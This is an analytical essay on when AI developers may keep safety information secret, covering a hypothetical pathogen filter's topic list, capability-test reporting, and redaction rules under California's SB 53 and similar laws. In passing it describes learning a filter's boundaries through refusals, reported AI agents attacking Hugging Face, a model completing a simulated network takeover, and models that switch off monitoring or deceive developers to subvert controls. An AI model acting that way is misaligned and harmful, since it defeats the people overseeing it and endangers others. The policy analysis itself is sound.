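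According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier accepted that bioterrorism could be a problem but thought nobody would bother modifying bird flu when terrorists had much easier and probably more effective options. This is a good reply when the information only adds a difficult method to easy ones.

The difficulty of dangerous methods is less reassuring with AI, because the fear is that models will make them easier. Someone who cannot use an entry on the topic list now might be able to use it next year with a better model's help. He could also take the list to a competitor with weaker filters, so a developer that published its list would increase the risk from other companies' products as well as its own.

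The added harm from publication is the severity of a catastrophe multiplied by the amount that publication adds to its probability. An epidemic could kill millions of people, but publishing the definition of a threshold would add practically nothing to the chance of one. The premise that the added harm would be large is easily confused with the claim that an epidemic would be terrible, and NSABB's own standard leaves room for this confusion. The board favoured unrestricted publication unless people could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or unless the risks of misuse were so great that "no amount of potential benefits can justify" them. A developer could use the second exception to hide almost anything, since it can always describe a big enough catastrophe.

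### What everyone else would lose

Scrutiny can improve a safeguard. Outside virologists who read the topic list might find dangerous topics the developer missed and harmless ones that don't belong on it. Secrecy can therefore reduce safety as well as legitimacy.

Test results have a similar use. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards and report both results. A model may fail to help an attacker because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share it. A jailbreak won't do much harm in the first case, but in the second, safety depends on the refusal. A reader who sees only one result can't tell which case applies.

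Bowen and colleagues' example of vague reporting is Meta's one-sentence statement about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Meta said it had not detected a meaningful increase in malicious actors' abilities, but didn't make clear whether it had tested the model with or without safeguards. That detail would have helped readers a good deal and attackers hardly at all, so security can't explain the omission. Bowen and colleagues accept that some details should stay private, but they want companies at least to say publicly whether a model has crossed specific performance thresholds.

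Government testers have published far more than that. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic, its developer, considered too powerful for general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

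AISI continued to publish exact figures. A month later it tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same network and 3 of 10 on a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the second simulation as an industrial control system. With only ten attempts, some of the rise from three to six could be luck, and readers can judge this only because AISI published the number of attempts.

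An attacker who read these figures would learn that such a model can break into weakly defended networks, which is an attention hazard. The figures would not show him how to do it, and he couldn't simply sign up for the model. The defenders of those networks learned the same fact and could act on it by following AISI's advice to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. AISI also helped readers judge the risk by disclosing that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

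Deciding to publish a model's scores is harder when the model is publicly available, because an attacker can act on a high score the same day. But OpenAI released Astra along with many of its scores, so at least two institutions with good reason to fear attackers have decided that exact figures are worth publishing.

Secrecy harms defenders more for some kinds of information than for others, because they lose little when they couldn't have acted on what is withheld. Both sides in the flu dispute were therefore right to ask whether health officials could use the list of mutations. The majority thought officials would use it, and the dissenters thought they couldn't use it in time. Virologists could easily act on the topic list by telling the developer about mistakes. But the developer is usually the one who can repair a weakness in a filter, so telling the developer alone achieves most of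 what publishing the weakness would.

### Why a live test should be secret

There is a case for keeping test questions secret even where there are no attackers, because a model that saw the questions in training may recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Schools keep history exams secret until the day they are sat for a similar reason. If pupils had already seen the questions, their marks would be a poor measure of how much history they know.

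Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple formula. The usefulness of a test question for telling the best models apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, since a question that every model can answer, or that none can, doesn't distinguish between them. The exposure z runs from 0, when the question is completely unknown to developers and their models, to 1, when it is completely predictable. Suppose θ equals c, so that φ is 1. The question's usefulness is then 1 if nobody has seen it, but falls to 0.2 if it leaks and z rises to 0.8.

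Replacing test questions is expensive because few people can write ones that the best models can't answer. Esposito and Zhang studied pay on a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI systems, and found that the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

A developer may keep a test secret even if every answer in it is harmless, because seeing the questions in advance could improve a model's score. This reason no longer applies once the developer stops using the test, so it can then publish the old questions unless some of them are dangerous in themselves. The reason never applies to a threshold's definition, because developers are supposed to know the definition when they build a model, and knowing it doesn't make the model any better at the test.

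Esposito and Zhang also argue that the procedures for a secret test should be public, including who writes the questions, how the testers check for leaks and when they retire a question. They assume in their model that publishing questions weakens a test and publishing procedures strengthens it, but they haven't measured either effect. The assumption about procedures is plausible because a secret test is easy to manipulate. A developer that wanted its model to stay below a bioweapons threshold could quietly retire the questions that the model answers best.

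### Whether something narrower would do

In March 2012, nothing short of full secrecy would have kept the flu details from attackers, but only because nobody had built a system for sharing them with trusted scientists. The whole board, including the dissenters, said such a system was critically needed.

A developer's topic list is easier to share confidentially than the flu data, which would have had to reach health officials in many countries, including some that the United States might not have trusted. A handful of reviewers could find most of the list's mistakes, and they could read it at the developer's office. METR's access to unpublished passages of an Anthropic risk report suggests that such arrangements can work. A developer that has had years to arrange a review and hasn't done so can hardly use the lack of one to argue for secrecy.

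Sometimes the developer can avoid creating the dangerous information. NSABB said that scientists and their funders should deal with possible misuse early in a research project, not when a paper is ready for publication. Similarly, a developer can use an exercise with a harmless organism to test whether its model helps novices. The answers are then much safer to show to other experts, but the developer learns less about how the model would perform with a dangerous organism.

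### Kerckhoffs's principle

Experts in computer security are often suspicious of safeguards that depend on secrecy. Their suspicion goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published a set of principles for military ciphers in 1883. The best known is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, a secret value the users choose, should have to stay hidden. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that designs inevitably reach the enemy through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering. An army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys the same day, but might need years to design a new machine.

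On this view, a filter that works only while its topic list is hidden is badly designed. The objection is serious, but a filter has nothing quite like a key. The owner of a cipher can replace a stolen key with any other number, but the developer can't replace the listed topics after a leak, because they are dangerous due to facts about biology.

Kerckhoffs wanted designers to assume that the enemy would eventually get hold of a cipher's design, but he didn't ask armies to publish it. An army can make that assumption and still lock up its machines. A developer that followed his advice would keep its topic list private but build its other safeguards so that a leak would weaken its defences without destroying them. One such safeguard is verifying users. A verified account is a little like a key, since the developer can cancel it if someone steals or misuses it. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only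 to vetted users, and this restriction therefore relies less on hidden rules than a secret topic list does.

### Learning the boundary by trying

Even without a leak, an attacker learns something about the list from every refusal. If he can reconstruct most of it this way, secrecy achieves little.

The developer can reply that discovering the entries by trial and error takes time and leaves a record. The developer may notice the attempts and suspend the account, and an attacker who has found some of the entries can't be sure how many he has missed. Publication would give everyone the complete list at once, including people who would never have made the effort to discover it. This reply is convincing for casual attackers but less so for a well-funded team.

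The developer could test how much of the list outsiders can reconstruct by giving the task to people who have never seen it. If they recovered most of it in a week, a determined attacker could too. Secrecy would then mainly keep the list from honest users such as the vaccine researcher, who has her own work to do and doesn't want to lose her account by trying to reconstruct it.

### Trade secrets and other motives

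Companies also keep secrets for reasons other than stopping attackers. Bostrom warns that policies for restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders in national security get much of their power from access to secrets. A developer might cite safety when it is really worried about helping a competitor or looking careless.

One way to check whether security justifies withholding information is to ask who would gain from its publication. Suppose a developer won't say how many novices took part in its pathogen test. The number would be useless to an attacker and of little use to a competitor, but a statistician could use it to judge whether the result was luck. The developer is probably withholding it because it is embarrassing. The developer's method for training its filter is a harder case, since competitors could copy it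 and attackers might learn something about the filter's limits.

A company can profit from withholding information that is dangerous to release, so a commercial motive doesn't refute the security argument. But security should carry more weight than commercial interest as a reason for secrecy. Preventing an epidemic might justify obstructing the vaccine researcher's work without a full explanation, but protecting market share does not. SB 53 lists trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for redaction, and a developer could say which applies to each item it withholds.

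Self-interest can also lead researchers to favour publication. Osterholm complained that flu researchers, who wanted their field's work published, had too much influence over the board. Bostrom, more generally, suggests bringing in outsiders because scholars tend to think their own field deserves promotion.

### An invented calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly risk of someone starting an epidemic with the model's help is 0.1%. If the developer publishes its topic list, attackers will find the filter easier to avoid, and the risk will rise by a fifth, or 0.02 percentage points. But outside experts will also read the list, and there is a 30% chance that they will find a flaw, such as a missing topic, whose repair would halve the original risk. On average, their scrutiny therefore removes 30% of 0.05 points, or 0.015 points, which is less than the 0.02 points added by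 making the filter easier to avoid.

With these figures, secrecy is slightly better than publication. But if attackers could learn most of the list anyway by making requests, so that publication raised the risk by only a twentieth, or 0.005 points, publication would be better.

| | Attackers learn a lot from publication | Attackers could learn most of it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk if the list is secret | 0.100% | 0.100% |
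| Added by publication | +0.020 points | +0.005 points |
| Removed by scrutiny, on average | −0.015 points | −0.015 points |
| Yearly risk if the list is public | 0.105% | 0.090% |

The best policy in each column of the table doesn't depend on how likely or how terrible the epidemic is. If the yearly risk were 1% instead of 0.1%, every figure would be ten times as large and the same policies would still be best. A developer therefore can't justify withholding information just by describing the catastrophe, because scrutiny would also help to prevent it. The size of the risk matters when the developer weighs safety against something the table leaves out, such as the researcher's lost months.

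The result in the first column is also fragile. If the chance that outsiders would find the flaw were 40% instead of 30%, scrutiny would remove 0.02 points and the two policies would be equally safe. When the figures are this uncertain, the developer has some reason to wait, since it can publish a secret list later but can't take back a published one. This supports keeping the list secret while the developer finds out more, but not indefinitely.

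The calculation compares only complete secrecy with complete publication. Suppose the developer instead shows the list to a few independent virologists. Because fewer people see the list, the chance that someone finds the flaw is only 20%, and the chance of a leak adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk. The yearly risk is then 0.091%. That is clearly better than either policy in the first column and almost as good as publication in the second, so a developer that doesn't know which column it is in should probably choose private review.

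In practice the developer would supply most of these figures, and scrutiny might embarrass it. An outsider who thought publication would raise the risk by a twentieth rather than a fifth would find this hard to prove without seeing the list.

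## Redaction under SB 53 and similar laws

A developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it expects readers to accept a reason they can't fully check. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish documents about catastrophic risk but lets them redact those documents if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can.

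### Who has to publish, and what

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

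Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An epidemic started by an attacker with the model's expert help could easily qualify. The definition excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form from sources other than foundation models, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not create a catastrophic risk.

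A large developer must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework, which documents its protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating these risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, applies mitigations and uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

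Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must state the model's release date, languages and intended uses, along with any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that usually comes out with a model.

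A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, or breaks its own framework, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company that has just reached the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty provision doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they have some of the same duties.

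### Leaving things out without redacting them

The developer in the pathogen example could meet much of this with a few sentences. Its framework might explain that the model crosses the threshold if it gives significant help to novices, and that the developer then filters biology requests. Its transparency report would state that users may not seek help making pathogens more dangerous. No provision requires the developer to publish its refusal triggers.

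A court would probably not read "generally applicable restriction" as covering every topic on a filter's list, even though the filter blocks those topics for everybody. The phrase appears in a list with intended uses and supported languages, which tell customers roughly what the product is for. A critic would have a better argument against a developer that knowingly blocks a wide band of harmless virology and publishes only "no misuse", because that developer has arguably left out a restriction that the Act requires it to state. Limits on particular accounts, like those OpenAI applies to users it considers higher risk, are not generally applicable and so seem to fall outside this requirement.

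The developer can therefore keep its topic list secret without redacting anything, because the list was never in the document. It also does not have to explain the omission, since developers must describe and explain only what they redact.

Summaries can also withhold details. The Act requires only a summary of test results, so a developer could write that "participants with the model performed markedly better" without giving the number of participants or the size of the difference. Unlike a marked redaction, such a summary does not show readers where something was left out, so they may not know to ask about it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, treats the two methods as interchangeable, allowing the company's disclosures to be "redacted or summarized where necessary", for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

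The legislature dropped redacted publication in one area, the risks from a company's internal use of its models. Amendments removed assessments of these risks from the public documents, and large developers instead send confidential summaries to the state. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that high-level public disclosures, redacted public reports and secure audits can deal with most of the dangers of openness about internal use. If so, the public could have received redacted assessments.

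### The redaction clause

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact documents it publishes to comply with the section, but only as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

The Act allows redactions to protect the developer's own cybersecurity, but not anyone else's. If a model discovered an unknown flaw in another company's software, as OpenAI's Astra did, the developer would have to justify redacting the details on the ground of public safety, which is much broader and which the Act doesn't define.

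The statute does not define "necessary" either. Suppose the pathogen report contains a table with columns for the exercise, the number of novices, their scores and the model's best answer. Only the answers are dangerous. On a loose reading, the developer could remove the whole table, since this does protect the public. On a strict reading, it could remove only the answers, since that would be enough to protect the public. The strict reading better fits the word's ordinary meaning. It also fits the legislature's findings, which list greater public access to information about frontier AI as a benefit of transparency.

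Even on the strict reading, the redaction clause doesn't require anyone to weigh what readers lose. Suppose a competitor could infer something about the developer's training method from the filter's error rate. Hiding the rate may then be necessary to protect a trade secret, however minor the secret and however much virologists need the rate. The security argument for secrecy included the premise that the public would lose less from secrecy than from publication. The clause has no equivalent condition, so it can permit redactions that aren't justified.

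The developer must also "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. The character is presumably the kind of material removed, and the justification is the reason for removing it. For example, "We have removed 40 questions and the model's answers, because the answers contain working laboratory methods" supplies both. "Redacted for safety" gives a reason but hardly describes what was removed. "Redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety" only repeats the statute, so a reader could not tell which interest was at stake.

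This duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some qualification is needed because an accurate label can reveal the secret. Labelling a gap "how to defeat the filter by splitting a request into three parts" would reveal the method, but the developer could call it "a known weakness of the filter". Since a vaguer description is nearly always available, the qualification should usually shorten the description without removing it.

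The wording leaves open whether a developer can redact something without mentioning the redaction at all. Suppose that a report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only the radiological chapter has a gap. Readers would guess that the tests had found something there, however the developer labelled the gap. The developer might decide that any description would be unsafe and close up the text to hide the gap. Readers would then not know that a redaction existed, a situation called meta-secrecy, and the developer alone would have decided to conceal it.

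There is a good argument that the Act does not let a developer omit findings without any notice. The developer could put the same sentence in every report: "Some chapters may omit findings that we cannot describe." Like a Glomar response, this sentence would not reveal whether any particular chapter omits something. No safety concern rules it out, so the developer must presumably include it. But a developer that omitted findings without notice would be hard to catch.

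The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves evidence of what it withheld, and someone who later obtained the original could compare it with the published justification. But the provision does not identify anyone entitled to read the original, or require the developer to restore a passage once the danger has passed. A developer that redacted a description of a weakness in its filter and fixed the weakness a month later could keep the description redacted and delete the original after five years.

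### Who checks that a redaction is necessary

The developer decides for itself what to redact. No official approves redactions in advance, and the Act doesn't require the developer to give the state an unredacted copy of its framework or transparency report. The Attorney General could argue that a document with unnecessary gaps isn't a "compliant document" and sue for a penalty, but he would first need some reason to suspect that the gaps were unnecessary. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the Act gives private parties no right of action for noncompliance, so readers can't sue over the gaps. Every transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, which the vaccine researcher could use, but the Act doesn't require anyone to answer her.

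An employee is more likely than an outsider to know that a redaction is unjustified, for example, that the company hid a table because the results were embarrassing. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. But the legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. In November 2026 a panel of experts advising Newsom recommended covering contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

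The Act's ban on false statements also limits redaction. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Suppose the pathogen developer ran four exercises, and in the fourth, novices with the model did much better than those without it. If the developer reported that "the model gave novices no significant help" and redacted the fourth result, the published text would be misleading. It could redact the details of that exercise, but it would have to correct the sentence.

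The ban would also prohibit a developer that conceals its filter from telling users that it has no unpublished safeguards against biological misuse, because that would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Saying nothing about the filter would probably be lawful, unless the silence made something else the developer had said misleading. Kant's test also allows silence about a policy that the developer could have announced.

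The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless statement isn't exempt. The exemption seems fair for capability tests, because a developer may honestly but wrongly conclude that its model falls below a threshold. It probably wouldn't protect a developer that deliberately removed the result that contradicted its summary.

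Redacted records are part of a dispute between California and OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, concerns a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI disputes that it is uncooperative. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, CBS News quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and reports that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

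Bonta brought the suit under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so it doesn't test the redaction clause. But that clause, section 22757.12(f), covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53. It doesn't itself entitle a company to redact what it gives an investigator, though other laws might. If Bonta or a successor demanded the original of a redacted framework, the developer should still have it because of the five-year retention rule.

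### Redaction in practice, and vague drafting

The public version of one Anthropic risk report omits five passages that METR could read. Such a report may contain more than SB 53 requires. The law requires developers to describe redactions made "pursuant to" its redaction clause, and a developer might argue that this duty doesn't cover a passage it never had to publish. The same uncertainty affects system cards, which mix the required summaries with voluntary material.

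Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic withheld in their September 2026 announcements was left out rather than redacted. They summarized their tests as refusal rates and verdicts, so a reader has to work out what is missing.

Vague drafting can hide the same information as redaction. Suppose the pathogen developer has decided internally that "significant help" means that novices with the model complete at least twice as many steps as novices without it. If it publishes this definition with the word "twice" blacked out, everyone can see that a number is missing, and the developer must explain why. If it publishes only "significant help", it hides the same number and owes no explanation, even though it has told readers less.

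The developer may use a vague term like "significant help" because it has no number yet, or because it doubts that any single number would capture what its experts look for. The term is then an honest account of an imprecise standard. The developer is concealing its standard if the people who apply the threshold use a more exact rule than the published one, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether they do.

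*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, says that early decisions, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. In its account, SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. A framework that contains only vague commitments gives officials very little to verify. But the report also warns of an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

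The dilemma is a reason for the state not to choose the number of steps that counts as significant help, since the exercise might turn out to be a poor measure, but it is little reason to let a developer hide its own choice. California could require a developer to publish whatever measure it uses, or to state that it has none, and still let it change the measure as the science improves. A developer that thought publishing its measure would help attackers could redact it and explain why.

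A developer can also remove a commitment by revising the framework, which, unlike redaction, leaves no visible gap in the text. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared the changes with what the companies had said about them. He then counted the material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, that a reader could not identify from the company's own account.

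Under his strict standard, a change counts as silent if the account doesn't give its direction. Under his lenient standard, it counts as silent only if the account doesn't even mention its general subject. For example, the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 contained five material changes, and Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that showed all of them. For readers who relied only on the version history and changelog, two of the five changes (40%) would have been silent under the strict standard and one (20%) under the lenient standard.

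When companies published an account of a revision but no redline, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict standard and 30% on the lenient one. About 75% of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Weakenings were silent 70% of the time and strengthenings 52%. If companies were only careless, we would expect their summaries to miss both kinds equally often, so the difference suggests that they are more willing to mention changes that make them look good, although it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide the others.

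These figures deserve some caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu, who had designed the scheme and expected to find silence. However, he checked the results with repeated runs, and his corrections mostly moved changes out of the fully silent category. The study also covers revisions since the first frameworks appeared, so it doesn't measure compliance with SB 53.

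One weakness of SB 53 is that it requires companies to justify a material modification but not to list what changed. A company could write that it had "updated the framework to reflect new evidence" without mentioning that it had dropped its promise of outside testing. Readers could compare the two versions themselves only if they had kept the old one. Zhu found that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the company has removed the first three from the website where it publishes the document. Readers therefore can't check Anthropic's account of the changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each change, which would take little work because anyone who edits a document can produce a redline.

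### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally had different redaction terms. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version signed in December 2025 let a developer redact trade secrets, personal information and certain other material from its published safety protocol. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was in use and for five more years. It also had to keep detailed test results.

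Lawmakers then replaced the whole article. The law firm Davis Polk summarizes the new redaction terms in words that closely follow California's. According to its summary, redactions must be "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with law. Published versions must describe the character and justification of each redaction, and developers must keep the unredacted information for five years. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

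The new terms protect readers better in one way, because they list the grounds for redaction and require an explanation, but they protect readers less by shortening the retention period. Suppose a developer publishes a redacted framework when it releases a model, and keeps the model in service for six years. The first version of the RAISE Act would have required the developer to keep the unredacted original for eleven years. Under the amended version, the developer could delete it after five, while people were still using the model. Even for a model in service for only two years, the period falls from seven years to five. An investigator is most likely to want the original after something has gone wrong, which may be late in a model's life.

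Illinois also modeled its law, SB 315, on SB 53, but added a requirement that large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and Mondaq calls the audit requirement the first of its kind. If the auditor can read the unredacted framework, someone outside the company can judge whether its redactions are necessary. Where the framework is vague, the auditor can also ask what number the staff actually use.

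On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the laws of all three states. A single document for several states saves work and makes comparison easier, but it also lets the statutes strongly influence what the public gets to read. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that developers may treat a proposed standard as a ceiling rather than a floor. They could treat a statute the same way. A developer that publishes only what the three laws require will publish no refusal triggers and probably no error rates for its filters.

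The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice relies partly on a regulator. According to Zhu, companies that sign the code must maintain a safety framework and give each update to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Because the office receives every version, it can notice when a commitment disappears, even if the company's public account doesn't mention it. California instead relies on publication and on readers to notice changes. Neither arrangement requires the company to identify each change, so the AI Office would still have to compare the versions line by line.

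### The pathogen documents

Suppose the developer in the example puts everything it knows into its framework and transparency report, then decides what to redact. It must keep the prohibition and the definition of the threshold. Attackers gain almost nothing from either, so removing them could hardly be necessary for public safety.

The developer has to consider each part of the test results separately. Removing the verdict would defeat the purpose of the report. An attacker who knows the verdict would learn little more from the scores and the number of novices, so it would be hard to show that removing them was necessary. The model's best answers are the clearest case for redaction on public safety grounds, and the developer can easily describe what it removed. It may also remove the test questions if they are dangerous. If it removes them only to keep the test usable, public safety is still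 a plausible ground, because a spoiled test could miss a dangerous ability in the next model.

If the developer redacted the topic list, the vaccine researcher would learn more than the Act guarantees her. The developer might print "Appendix B: about 200 topics in virology and toxicology that our filter blocks, removed because attackers could use the list to evade it." She would learn that the filter exists, roughly how much it covers and why she can't read the entries, and she could ask for a review of her case. If the developer never wrote Appendix B, she would learn none of this from its documents. A better clause would require developers to disclose the existence of any unpublished list they use to refuse the public's requests, whether or not it appears in a document.

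Redacting known weaknesses of the filter is easier to justify. The developer has a strong public-safety reason, and its own cybersecurity may be a second reason. It can still publish how many serious weaknesses it knows about and how quickly it fixes them. Once a weakness is fixed, the reason for secrecy is much weaker, unless the same trick works on other companies' filters.

Trade secrets need separate treatment because they serve the developer and not the public. When the developer hides the model's answers, the researcher loses some information, but the secrecy also protects her and others. When it hides how it trained the filter so that competitors can't copy the method, she loses information for the sake of the developer's profits. There is some justification for this too, since a company may spend less on a filter that its competitors can copy for free. But this only justifies hiding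 the method, not the filter's error rate, which measures how well the method works.

The developer might claim the topic list as a trade secret because it paid experts to write it. Withholding it on that ground may be lawful, but trade secrecy would be a poor reason to hide the list from other developers. If a competitor copied a good list, its filter would improve and everyone would be slightly safer.

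SB 53 doesn't hold redactions for trade secrets to a stricter test than redactions for public safety. The reader's only protection is the developer's duty to state a justification, so where both grounds apply, as with test questions that are expensive to produce and dangerous to publish, the developer should name both. If the danger later passes, the developer would have to defend the remaining secrecy on commercial grounds alone.

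## Confidential reporting to governments

Readers of a redacted report have to trust the developer that the redactions were necessary. They would have to trust it less if someone acting for them had read the original. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state some things they can keep from the public, though it doesn't require them to give officials the originals of redacted documents. If a government can know confidential information on the public's behalf, a developer may be able to keep dangerous information secret and still be accountable for it.

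### Two channels to one office

Both kinds of confidential report go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, which prepares California for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use inside the company. For example, an unreleased model used to write software might switch off the monitoring meant to keep it under control.

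Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. The developer gives the date, explains why the event counts as a critical safety incident, briefly describes it and states whether it involved internal use. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the reports are meant to ensure that officials track severe events and deal with them in time. The Act, whose text AGORA reproduces, treats the two kinds of report quite differently.

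| | Internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send them | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Must Cal OES review them? | Not stated | Yes |
| May Cal OES pass them on? | Not stated | Yes, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies |
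| Can the public demand them under the records law? | No | No |
| Does the annual report cover them? | No | Yes, from January 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, but the office doesn't have to review those reports.

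Cal OES must restrict an internal-use summary to staff with a specific need to know, and the Act gives the office no express power to show it to legislators, so the summary may go no further than its first few readers. Officials may choose to share incident reports more widely, but they must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

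Californians can normally request documents that their government holds, but the Act exempts both kinds of report from the state's public-records law, along with reports from whistleblowers. The Legislature explained in the Act that such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Anyone can read that the reports exist and why they are secret, so this is not meta-secrecy. But the explanation supports less secrecy than the exemption allows, because Cal OES could withhold a dangerous paragraph and release the rest of the report. A developer may redact its public documents only where necessary, whereas Cal OES can withhold an entire incident report, including the date.

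From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. According to another analysis for the California Assembly, a July 2025 version of the bill required the Attorney General to publish a summary of this kind. The enacted provision does not expressly require publication.

Anonymizing these reports will also be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If Cal OES wrote that a group of AI agents had broken into a company that hosts AI models, every informed reader would know whose agents they were. Readers would learn little if it wrote only that "one developer reported one incident".

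Lawyers may disagree about whether a developer can redact the internal-use summaries it sends to Cal OES. The law firm Goodwin advises that it can, on the same grounds as for public documents. However, the redaction clause applies when a developer "publishes" documents, and sending Cal OES a confidential summary isn't publishing it. Goodwin's reading would also defeat much of the purpose of a confidential channel. The dispute may matter little in practice, because the developer writes the summary and can decide what to leave out.

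### What neither channel carries

Suppose the developer in the pathogen example tests whether its public model helps novices. The test concerns misuse by customers, not the company's internal use, so the developer summarizes the results in its public transparency report. It doesn't have to send Cal OES the full results, the model's best answers, the filter's topic list or the filter's known weaknesses. So the confidential channels don't make up for what the developer left out of its public documents.

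Now suppose an attacker gets past the filter and obtains a working method. The developer notices an hour later and closes his account, but he still has the method. The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
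3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

The attacker hasn't hurt anyone yet and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so this isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply either, however imminent the danger, because it covers only events that already meet the definition. A responsible developer would surely call the police, but the law's reporting rules wouldn't require a report until the epidemic had started.

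### Whether officials can stand in for the public

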